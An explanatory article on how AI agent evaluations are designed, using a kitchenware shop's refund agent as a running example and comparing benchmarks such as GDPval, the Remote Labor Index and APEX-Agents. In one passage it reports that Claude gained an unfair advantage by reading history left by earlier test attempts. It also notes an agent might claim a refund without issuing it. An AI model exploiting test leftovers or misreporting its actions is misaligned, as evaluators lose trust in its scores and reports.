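# Choosing what an AI agent evaluation measures, and whether its tools should be live or simulated

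## What does the designer of an agent evaluation have to decide?

An agent evaluation tests an AI system that takes actions as well as writing text. The system receives a task and some tools, works until it finishes or gives up, and is scored on the result. Developers run these tests while building a product, companies run them before relying on one, and researchers publish large sets of them, called benchmarks, to compare models. Earlier tests of language models mostly consisted of a question and an answer. An agent takes many steps and changes things along the way, so the designer also has to supply an environment that responds to its actions and decide how much of that environment should be real.

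### A shop's refund agent

An online kitchenware shop might want an AI model to handle its refund requests. The model would work as an agent, which means it would carry out tasks by using tools and reading the results. A tool is a function, service or program that the agent can call. This agent would have a mailbox, an order database and a payment tool that refunds customers' cards.

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order and finds that the kettle cost $38 and arrived nine days ago. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires a manager to handle any above $100. So the agent uses the payment tool to refund $38 and replies to the customer.

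To test this, the designer turns the request into a task, which is one job with a fixed starting point and a standard for success. The environment is everything the agent acts on during the test, including the tools, the files, the data and any real or simulated people. A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the agent did the task. The score is usually the share of tasks that the agent passed. The harness, which is easy to overlook, is the program that feeds the model its messages, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

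An agent often calls its tools through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common interface standard, the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* lists servers for files, databases, team chat and calendars among its common examples. A call is a short message, such as the sample in the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which names a tool, "search", and gives it one argument, "otters". The same announcement reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits.

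An agent using such an interface sees only the tools' names, their descriptions and the results they return, so a test designer can swap the program behind them. *AgentOrch* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, keeps one set of tool names and arguments and connects it either to the real services or to a local simulation. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation, the payment company runs an MCP server for its service, and an administrator can set agents' access separately for live mode and for a sandbox.

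*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into what to evaluate and how to evaluate it. For the refund agent, this means the designer has to choose six things: the ability to measure, the tasks that represent it, the environment, the grader, the number of attempts, and the conclusion the score should support.

### The ability and the tasks that stand for it

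The shop's owner might want to know what share of last month's requests the agent would have closed correctly, or whether the agent has good judgement about refunds. Only the first can be counted. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social scientists' term "construct" for the second kind of quantity, and contrasts it with a person's height, which can be measured directly with a tape measure. In an agent evaluation, the construct is the ability the designer wants to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) makes choosing between a construct and a directly measurable criterion the first step in validating any evaluation.

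An evaluation measures a construct through tasks, which may not represent it well. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the intended ability and not something else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain from a phenomenon to a task, then to a metric, and finally to a claim about the phenomenon. For the shop, the phenomenon is judgement in applying the refund policy, the tasks are refund requests, and the metric is the share of correct decisions. The claim is that an agent with a high share has good judgement.

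Representativeness is how closely the tasks and environment match the work someone wants to draw a conclusion about. Bean and colleagues treat the items in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, so it matters how the designer picks them. Representativeness is different from construct validity, and a test can have either one without the other.

Suppose the designer draws 200 requests at random from last month's mail, and 180 of them deserve a refund. The sample represents the shop's mail well, but an agent that refunds everyone without opening the policy would score 90% on it. The owner could use that score to claim that the agent would have decided about 90% of last month's requests correctly, but not that it has good judgement.

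Suppose the designer writes 60 requests in pairs. The two messages in a pair match except for one fact that settles the case, such as delivery 29 days ago in one and 31 days ago in the other. An agent that refunds everybody scores 50%, and one that scores near 100% has almost certainly applied the policy. The 60 messages therefore have good construct validity for policy judgement. But real customers forget their order numbers, complain about two parcels at once, or reply to an old newsletter, so the score gives the owner little evidence of how the agent would handle the real mailbox.

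In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman also list construct validity and generalization beyond the test setting as separate open problems.

### Four kinds of tool environment

The designer's next decision is what happens when the agent calls the payment tool to refund $38 on order 4471.

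Live tools are real services in their current state, so the call reaches the payment company and $38 leaves the shop's account. The response is authentic, including any delays and expired passwords, but the effects are real too. If the agent types $380 by mistake, somebody has to get the money back. Live tools also drift, which means their answers change over time while the test stays the same. If the order database shows in June that a package was delivered nine days ago, it will show in August that the package was delivered 70 days ago, and the right decision on the same message will change from a refund to a refusal.

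Replay means answering the agent's calls with recorded responses from the real service. Someone has already made this refund, either for real or in the provider's sandbox, and saved the confirmation. When the agent sends the same call, it gets the saved confirmation and no money moves. Replay has no response for a call that nobody recorded. If the agent first offers the customer a partial refund of $20, which may be sensible, the designer must return an error or find a response elsewhere. *ParaAgent* (2026), which describes an environment for training agents, combines several methods for this reason. Fixed rules check each call and inject occasional failures, a cache supplies stored responses, and a language model writes responses to valid calls.

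A replica is a working copy of a service, with its own code and data, that the designer can reset. Here the refund call runs the replica's code, which finds order 4471 in its database, records a refund of $38 and returns a confirmation. If the agent looks the order up again, it sees the refund. If it tries to refund the kettle twice, it gets an error, provided the replica's builder included that rule. *ClawsBench* (2026) uses replicas of Gmail, Google's calendar, documents and file storage, and the chat service Slack, each with the same addresses and error codes as the original and its own small database. A replica can also be much simpler. The shop in *τ-bench* (2024) has 15 tools, written as Python functions, and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Yao, Shinn and colleagues deliberately kept its data structures and rules as simple as they could.

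A model-simulated tool uses a language model in place of a real service or a copy of one. The model receives the agent's call, usually with a description of the tool, and writes a plausible response, such as a confirmation that $38 was refunded, with a reference number. This works for almost any call, including the partial refund that the recordings couldn't handle, and nobody has to build a payment system. But the reference number refers to nothing, so when the agent checks the order five steps later, the model has to produce an answer consistent with the refund it made up. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, name hallucination and inconsistent responses as the weaknesses of this method.

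A simulated tool's fidelity is how closely it behaves like the real one. The term also applies to simulated users, which are language models that play the person the agent is serving. Many tasks need one because they require a customer who answers questions. In τ-bench, the model playing the customer gets a hidden instruction. One instruction tells it to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and who is in debt, sad and very brief. The simulated user sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, much as a real customer would. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final state of the database could satisfy both the customer and the policy, however the conversation went.

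### The grader

An agent can write "your refund is on its way" without calling the payment tool. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. A grader can examine either. For a refund task much like the shop's, the Anthropic guide sketches a grader that checks whether the refund went through, confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and has a language model judge whether the reply showed empathy.

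The environment limits what the grader can examine. After a run on a replica, a program can compare the database with the correct final state, as τ-bench does. Its grader also searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed, and a task passes only if both checks succeed. When a model simulates the tools, there may be no database to inspect, in which case the grader has only the transcript.

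Checking the outcome can also miss failures. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, which their shop's policy forbids. *Agent-Diff* (2026) adds that a grader should look for unwanted changes. An agent fails the task if it refunds the kettle but also cancels the customer's next order.

### The number of attempts

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that refunds the kettle correctly this morning may get it wrong this afternoon. A single attempt per task doesn't show this variation. The designer can run each task several times and report the average, but an average of 80% may still make the shop too confident in the agent.

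Suppose the agent correctly handles a customer's message about a cracked kettle 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. If three customers write in with this problem, the chance that it handles all three correctly is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. For eight customers, the chance is about 17%.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k independent attempts. The similarly named pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@3 is about 99%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several suggestions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit a shop issuing refunds, because the shop can't send several and keep only the best one.

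Evaluators calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. The order matters because agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^k. For example, two agents might both average 80% across ten tasks. One succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so its pass^3 is 51%. The other always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on two, so its pass^3 is 80%. The shop could still use the second agent by sending those two kinds of request to a person.

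The designer doesn't know the true success rate, only that c of n attempts succeeded. To estimate the chance that k attempts all succeed, the formula in τ-bench divides the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With eight successes in ten attempts and k = 3, that is 56 divided by 120, or about 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but this shortcut overestimates the chance on average.

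This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, so the environment has to keep one attempt from affecting the next. With a live payment tool, the kettle in order 4471 has already been refunded when the second attempt begins. Anthropic recommends starting every attempt in a clean environment and mentions cases in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier attempts.

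### The conclusion, and how real the test should be

The designer needs to know from the start what conclusion the evaluation is meant to support. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, puts defining objectives before running any test. Keller and colleagues note that a measurement's validity depends partly on the claims people base on it.

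A researcher might use the refund test to learn which of two models is better at applying a policy, while the shop's owner might use it to decide whether to let this agent handle the mailbox unsupervised. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, address the researcher's question. They warn that a difference between two scores may come from the harness or a changed environment instead of the models, so they want the harness and environment held fixed. They compare this to a wind tunnel, which keeps the air's density, temperature and speed constant so that engineers can measure what a wing's shape contributes, even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. The owner, however, wants the test to include the varying conditions the agent would face in real use.

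Realism therefore has to be weighed against repeatability, safety and cost. Fang and colleagues consider feedback from live tools the most authentic, but frequent calls to these tools are slow and expensive, and keeping the services available is hard work. *AgentOrch* runs its tested models only on simulated tools, partly because live ones would send real messages and irreversibly alter real records. A replica avoids those dangers, but somebody has to build and check it. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) notes that offline copies written in code typically require extensive manual engineering, while language models that simulate the tools are easy to scale up but unreliable.

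The designer can also decide tool by tool which to leave live and which to simulate. Fang and colleagues treat every tool call as either reading from a database or writing to one, and the reading calls look much safer to leave live. The shop could let the agent consult the real order database and give it a replica of the payment tool. But if the agent refunds the kettle and then looks up order 4471 to check, it will find no refund, because the replica didn't update the real database, and a careful agent would then try the refund again.

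## How do designers decide which abilities to test?

The owner of the kitchenware shop knows what the refund agent is for, so the obvious place to find abilities to test is the shop's own mailbox. The designer of a public benchmark has no single customer and needs another way to define useful work. Recent designers have started from labour statistics, jobs that clients had already paid for, the daily work of a few professions, or an ability that earlier tests left out. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues, describes a trade-off between control and realism. Tasks that experts design from scratch have the most precise requirements, while tasks built around a professional's whole workspace come closest to a real assignment. Each starting point also brings rules about which tasks to keep, and those rules change what the score measures.

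### Labour statistics

OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval to find out, before the effects show up in economic data, how much economically valuable work AI models can do. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and are mostly digital. They took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had a language model label each task as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with relevant, important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily. This gave them 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

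Members of each occupation, with an average of 14 years' experience, then wrote 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work in response. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to use a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Other members of the occupation grade a model's work by comparing it with the expert's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the benchmark, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work matched or beat the expert's 47.6% of the time.

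The advantage of this method is that GDP shares, wages and the 60% threshold determine the list of occupations, so the designers' tastes have little influence. A critic who thinks the threshold is wrong can change it and see which occupations enter or leave the list. The method also led OpenAI to jobs that benchmark designers had mostly ignored, since many earlier agent tests concentrated on software.

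But the statistics only determine which occupations are included. Experts still had to choose the tasks, and they could choose only work that fits into a written request with some files attached. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Lawyers and nurses do many such tasks every week. So although the occupations come from the whole economy, GDPval measures only the ability to produce a good document or file from complete instructions.

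To test how much the complete instructions matter, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions because it had trouble working out the missing context. However, the professionals who graded the work rated 89% of the original requests as well specified by the standards of their jobs. Still, whoever writes a clear request has already worked out what needs doing, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

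### Work that someone has already paid for

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses almost no invented tasks. The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They hired 358 freelancers, bought samples of the freelancers' finished work, and added some projects from elsewhere online. After review, they rejected most of the 550 projects they had collected from freelancers, and the final set has 240 projects.

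Each project has a written brief, the input files and the version a professional delivered. One project is to make five short animations promoting a new set of earbuds, using a few pictures of the product. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours per project, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less, and the average price was $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

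The advantage of this starting point is that clients paid for most of the projects, so the benchmark's designers didn't have to guess which tasks are valuable or how good the results need to be. For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the Remote Labor Index slightly more realistic than GDPval in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison for the research group Epoch AI.

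The difficulty is that Mazeika and colleagues had to exclude work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or doing anything physical. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and anything that evaluators couldn't open in a web-based viewer, such as desktop software. A person can judge most of the remaining work by looking or listening. Its 23 categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio production and architecture. Brand and Burnham attribute the benchmark's tilt towards multimedia to the web-based viewer rule.

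Mazeika and colleagues also dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes the automation rate lower than it would be for freelance work in general. Leaving out conversations with clients probably makes it higher. Nobody has measured either effect, so an automation rate of 40% doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of remote work.

Judging by eye is risky because a deliverable can look better than it is. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a project that asks for a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator has to open the model to notice. The Center also built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while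 human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

Scores on the index have risen quickly. Manus, the best agent at the launch in October 2025, scored 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2% early in 2026, and in July the Center reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

The rise reflects changes to the test setup as well as better models. In the first evaluations, agents had an hour per project and a budget of at most $30. By July the Center allowed up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, so that the first could revise it. A designer who wants to know what AI can do at its best should make changes like these, but scores from before and after the changes measure different combinations of model and harness.

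The Center also found that projects that take people longer aren't harder for AI. Models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human hours increased. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding jobs that take people hours. In GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. A designer therefore can't count on longer jobs to make a test harder, at least when the jobs are as varied as those on Upwork.

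### Expert-written tasks in chosen professions

A designer who covers fewer jobs can build more of each job's working environment. Mercor, a company that connects experts with AI projects, took this approach in the benchmark *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). The company chose investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and began by asking 227 people in these professions how they spend their time.

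Next, they had teams of experts carry out made-up projects. In one, consultants planned how a wellness company could expand into new countries. Team members took roles such as partner or analyst, and one expert played the customer. For five to ten days they sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. Each team's files became a test environment, which the designers call a world. There are 33 worlds, with an average of 166 files each. Brand and Burnham describe the file systems as intentionally messy, with duplicates and half-finished projects unrelated to the task.

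The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. In one of the shortest, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in a set of annual accounts. This takes a single division, so most of the work is finding the right two numbers. A language model grades each answer against about four yes-or-no criteria, and the agent passes only if its answer meets all of them. Gemini 3 Flash did best at launch, passing 24.0% of the time. It solved 13.4% of the tasks in all eight attempts, a measure called pass^8.

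The argument for this approach is that it tests whether an agent can find the files it needs. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the files needed for the task, whereas a bank analyst has to find the current version of a financial model among several old ones. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a model developer's technical report, similarly contrasts GDPval's emphasis on the quality of a finished product across many occupations with APEX-Agents' emphasis on sustained work across many files under strict criteria. Vidgen and colleagues also checked that the tasks are feasible by giving 96 of them to experts who hadn't written or reviewed them, and who needed 1.37 hours on average.

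The main worry is how the experts made the tasks hard. While writing, they could run GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro on a draft and revise it in response. Brand and Burnham think it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop tries out refund requests on an agent and rewrites each one until the agent gets it wrong. Soon the test is full of messages from customers who bought two kettles on different days, returned one and want a refund for the other. A real customer could send any of these messages, but the owner would learn very little from the agent's score about how it would handle the next hundred emails.

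This kind of tuning could also distort comparisons between models, and it may have done so in the launch results. The three models that the experts could use while writing all scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while two models outside that group, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, scored 24.0% and 23.0%. Flash's lead of almost six points over Gemini 3 Pro is a little surprising because Flash is the lighter model. The pattern is only suggestive, however. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and may simply be better, and Grok 4, also outside the group, scored only 15.2%.

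The need for checkable answers shaped the tasks too. In the survey, consultants spent 15% of their core-activity time preparing and giving presentations, and bankers spent 12%. Only six of the 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit a presentation, while 422 require a written message. Meetings and communication take up another 28% of the professionals' working time, but the agents have no colleagues to talk to and are instructed not to ask for clarification. APEX-Agents is therefore a good test of finding and analysing information in a cluttered file system, which is an important part of these professionals' work but far from all of it.

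### What a high score would show

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared what these three benchmarks show about AI's economic usefulness. The table combines the main points of their comparison with the best scores at launch.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts in 44 occupations | Finished freelance projects | Experts in three professions |
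| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | Experts, by comparison with a professional's work | Human evaluators, by comparison with a professional's work | A language model, using a list of criteria |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

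The February figure for the Remote Labor Index is badly out of date, since the best score had nearly quadrupled by July. Newer results for the other two are harder to compare with the old ones. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The rating compares models' work with other models' work, so it doesn't show how often Opus 5 matches a professional. For APEX-Agents, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) points out that the public leaderboard uses the latest version of the tools and the models' maximum reasoning effort. Mercor's tool servers changed in July 2026, and scores from an older version, or from default effort, aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

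Brand and Burnham's main conclusion is that an AI system with even a very high score on these benchmarks would be very useful for isolated tasks but wouldn't replace whole jobs. Professionals would do less of the work by hand and spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers with coding agents already do. Their reason is that in all three benchmarks the agent receives one fixed request, works alone and submits its work once, while people in most offices go back and forth to settle what is wanted and have to keep their company's policies and plans in mind.

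This argument rests on how the tests are built, so the rise in scores since February doesn't weaken it. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score on their index might still do worse than people at the kinds of work it excludes.

GDPval has some numbers on how much the checking matters. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes for a task in the public part of the benchmark, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But a professional who uses GPT-5 has to review the result, which took 109 minutes on average, and has to do the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. GPT-5's work beat the expert's 39% of the time, so Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the professional would redo the other 61%. The expected time is then:

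4.5 minutes for the model + 109 minutes for the review + 0.61 × 404 minutes for redoing the work ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the model won every comparison and the other times stayed the same, the professional would finish about 3.6 times faster and spend almost all of the remaining time reviewing. The estimate is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores the time that companies already spend reviewing people's work. It also leaves out the harm from rare disasters, which could matter more. Experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables would have been catastrophic if someone had used them in real life.

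### An ability that earlier tests left out

Some designers start from a gap in the existing tests. In *JarvisBench*, Chen and Chen (2026), who work at the chip company NVIDIA, were interested in what happens when an agent is halfway through a long job and reaches a decision that only the user can make. By then the user is usually doing something else, and the agent guesses. Chen and Chen wanted to test a second AI model, called Jarvis, that watches the agent, notices such moments and asks the user a question.

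To find suitable tasks, they examined 69 existing agent benchmarks and went through 12 of them task by task, which gave them 2,038 candidates. They kept a task only if it met four conditions: the agent has enough information to start, a decision comes up only after some work, the decision is up to the user and isn't a fact the agent could look up, and a single short answer from the user would make the result much better. Suppose the kitchenware shop's owner asks an agent to write to every customer who is waiting for a delayed kettle. The agent can start right away, but while reading the supplier's emails, it learns that the same kettle is available now in bright orange. Whether to offer the orange kettle is up to the owner, and a short answer would make the letters much better.

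Chen and Chen rejected tasks that were hard only because the request left out an obvious detail. They ran each remaining task without the intermediary and read the record of the run. They kept a task only if the agent could do most of the work and lost points because it lacked the user's judgement, not because of a broken tool or an unfair grader. They ended up with 20 tasks for single agents and 10 larger projects, which they divided into 25 connected pieces of work for several agents.

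On the single-agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 out of 100 by itself. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the intermediary, it scored 83.1, and the user answered an average of only 0.7 questions per task. The benefit depended heavily on the working agent. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also the working agent, the intermediary added 4.9 points.

Such careful selection makes the scores easy to interpret. An agent that fails a task in APEX-Agents may have opened the wrong file, made an arithmetic mistake or run out of steps. Chen and Chen, by contrast, ruled out most other explanations in advance, so a low score without the intermediary and a high score with it are good evidence that the user's judgement made the difference.

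But the same selection limits what we can conclude from the size of the improvement. Chen and Chen kept only tasks that one answer from the user could plausibly repair, so asking should help. The 24 points that Opus 4.8 gained don't measure how often agents in ordinary use reach such a decision, or how much they would gain on average. The test also leaves out ordinary jobs on which any question would be a nuisance, so an intermediary that always interrupted once might score well. Chen and Chen partly address this by reporting the improvement per question asked. The set of tasks is small, and five of the seven kinds of need for the user's attention that they distinguish have only one single-agent task each. The user's answers come from a language model with a fixed profile.

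### Starting from one deployment

Someone about to deploy an agent can start by considering the damage it could do in that setting. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend three steps: identify the abilities that are critical in the deployment, measure them with suitable tests, and then try to make the agents fail under more difficult conditions. Their advice is for organisations that run several agents together, but most of it also applies to a single agent.

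For the first step, they suggest breaking the work down and looking for the mistakes that would do the most damage and the points where an error would go unnoticed. It can also help to consider what the organisation would require of a person hired for the job. Their main example is a manufacturer with one agent that forecasts demand and others that buy materials, plan production and arrange transport. The forecasting agent gets some of its figures from charts in business reports. If it misreads one, the other agents may order far too much of everything. So the forecasting agent has to read charts reliably. The purchasing and planning agents have to notice when an order is suddenly ten times its usual size, and the transport agent has to check whether the factory could produce that much.

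For the forecasting agent, the second step is to build a set of reports with charts in many styles, scales and levels of image quality. In the third step, the testers write the same kind of number in different ways, such as "105K", "105,000" and "105.000,00", to see which formats cause errors. They also plant one wrong figure in a simulation of the whole system and add up what it costs in unnecessary materials, overtime and transport. Finally, they show the resulting plans to a human manager and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem back to that figure.

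For the kitchenware shop, this approach would lead to a different test from a random sample of last month's emails. Perhaps only two requests in a hundred are for more than $100, so a random sample of 200 would contain about four, too few to show whether the agent reliably passes them on to a manager. But a mistake on one of these is expensive, and since the agent can use the payment tool by itself, the mistake may go unnoticed until the money has gone. The designer should therefore write many requests near or above $100, including some for $99 and $101, and might spend much less effort on testing whether the replies sound friendly. The owner can then see whether the agent has an ability the shop needs, which an average over typical emails wouldn't show.

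This method depends on anticipating the right failures, and the people who design a system often overlook the same problems it fails to handle. Reid and colleagues propose repeating the process, since stress tests and small pilot projects may expose a critical ability that the first analysis missed. The designer can then add it to the test. That helps, but a pilot is unlikely to reveal a mistake that happens once in ten thousand refunds.

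The method is also expensive, and its results are hard to apply elsewhere, since a shop with a different returns policy would learn little from this one's scores. Reid and colleagues accept ready-made benchmarks for common abilities such as reasoning or coding, as long as the organisation checks that the scores predict success in its own setting. They give the example of a benchmark of frequently asked customer questions, which is useful to a company only if agents that score well on it also satisfy real customers.

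## Do agent benchmarks represent real work?

Each of these benchmarks covers some part of human work, but together they could still leave most of it out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with the jobs people do in the United States. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks and include GDPval, nine projects from the Remote Labor Index, and many tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. To be included, a benchmark had to have the system act in an interactive environment, and at least some of its tasks had to correspond to real work.

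### Sorting tasks by job and by skill

Comparing benchmarks with real work requires a common way to describe both. O\*NET, which OpenAI used for GDPval, describes each occupation by the tasks, skills and knowledge it requires. A recent version has 18,797 task statements, according to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the work that people set up AI agents to do. Most tasks also have an importance score from one to five, which is the average of survey respondents' ratings.

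Wang and colleagues used O\*NET to sort work in two ways. Their domain taxonomy starts with 23 job families, such as business and financial operations. These divide into occupations, such as accountant, and then into tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. Their skill taxonomy sorts work by what the person is doing, regardless of occupation. It has four broad categories (information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others), which divide into 41 activities, such as getting information. A path is a route from the top of a taxonomy to a specific entry.

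GPT-5 then read each benchmark task together with the taxonomies and listed every path the task involves. For the refund on the cracked kettle, it might list customer service under office and administrative support, and the skills of getting information and working with computers. Mapping every task would have been expensive, so Wang and colleagues drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until further batches added almost no new paths. This left 10,288 tasks.

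Two people checked the model's mapping of 90 tasks and agreed with it 90.9% of the time for domains and 89.3% for skills. An appendix describes the check differently, with three graduate students, a larger sample, and agreement of 92% and 93%.

Some of the remaining disagreements are a problem because they concern what counts as computing. "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its subject, or to computing because somebody has to program it. Such cases were most common in two benchmarks, one of which, ColBench, supplied 860 of the sampled tasks, more than any other. Still, errors of this size are too small to produce the imbalance Wang and colleagues found.

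### Coverage and proportion

Wang and colleagues define coverage as follows:

coverage = number of different paths that the tasks reach ÷ number of paths in the taxonomy

Suppose the kitchenware shop divides its office work into five paths: refunds, delivery questions, product advice, supplier orders and bookkeeping. A test with 199 refund requests covers only one path, so its coverage is 20%. Adding one delivery question doubles coverage to 40%.

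The 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy. Skill coverage is higher because the same skills recur in many occupations. The percentages suggest that Wang and colleagues counted broad categories, since 56.5% is 13 of the 23 job families and 85.4% is 35 of the 41 activities. One task about a contract is then enough to count legal work as covered, and coverage of individual occupations would be much lower.

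GDPval covers 11 job families and 24 skills, and no other benchmark covers more of either. SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix reported faults in software projects, covers three families and seven skills. The Remote Labor Index covers five families, but that count is based on only nine of its 240 projects.

Coverage measures how many kinds of work appear in a test, but not whether they appear in the right proportions. The shop's test has a coverage of 40%, although 99.5% of its messages are refund requests. Adding one example of each missing kind of work would raise coverage to 100%, but the test would still consist almost entirely of refund requests.

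Computer and mathematical work dominates the study's benchmarks. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of the study, lists 8,622 examples in this domain, which would be about 45% of the 19,179 in the domain comparison. (That total exceeds the number of sampled tasks, probably because a task can count in several domains.) The 45% is only a rough guide, because the summary's count for management doesn't match the percentage in the study itself.

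Wang and colleagues put the same field at 7.6% of US employment, but the official figure is 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. Wang and colleagues may have divided by something smaller than total employment. The DeepLearning.AI summary mentions 5.2 million computer and mathematical workers, who would be 7.6% of only about 68 million people, less than half of the US workforce. The mismatch is even larger with the official figure.

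Other fields get very little attention even though people do much of the work on computers:

| Field | Share of benchmark examples | Share of the work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |

The last column comes from a language model that had to label each O\*NET task as either digital or physical. Some tasks fit neither label, such as persuading an employee not to resign. If the model labelled such tasks digital, 88% is too high an estimate of how much management work an agent could do through a computer.

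The benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues note that these account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation's workers are weighted by how important the skill is in their job. But the average share across all 41 skills is 2.4%, so neither skill is rare. Almost everyone needs information to do their job. It is more serious that the benchmarks neglect interacting with others, which is one of the four broad categories of skills and part of most jobs.

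The two measures are easy to confuse. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, claims in its headline that benchmarks ignore 92% of the US labour market. That figure is roughly 100% minus 7.6%. The benchmarks do include tasks from 13 job families, but far too few from most of them to match the labour market.

### Does unrepresentative mean badly chosen?

Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers have favoured convenience over economic importance. In software, it is easy to write clear instructions and check the result, often by running a program. It is much harder to write a grader for a manager's decision to reorganise a department, whose effects may take a year to appear. The Remote Labor Index fits this explanation, since it left out work that was slow or awkward to judge.

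The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, since a count of tasks can't show why designers chose them. Designers may also have started with software because agents were already useful there. The DeepLearning.AI summary defends the focus for that reason and compares software engineering to an incubator for agents that will later do other kinds of work.

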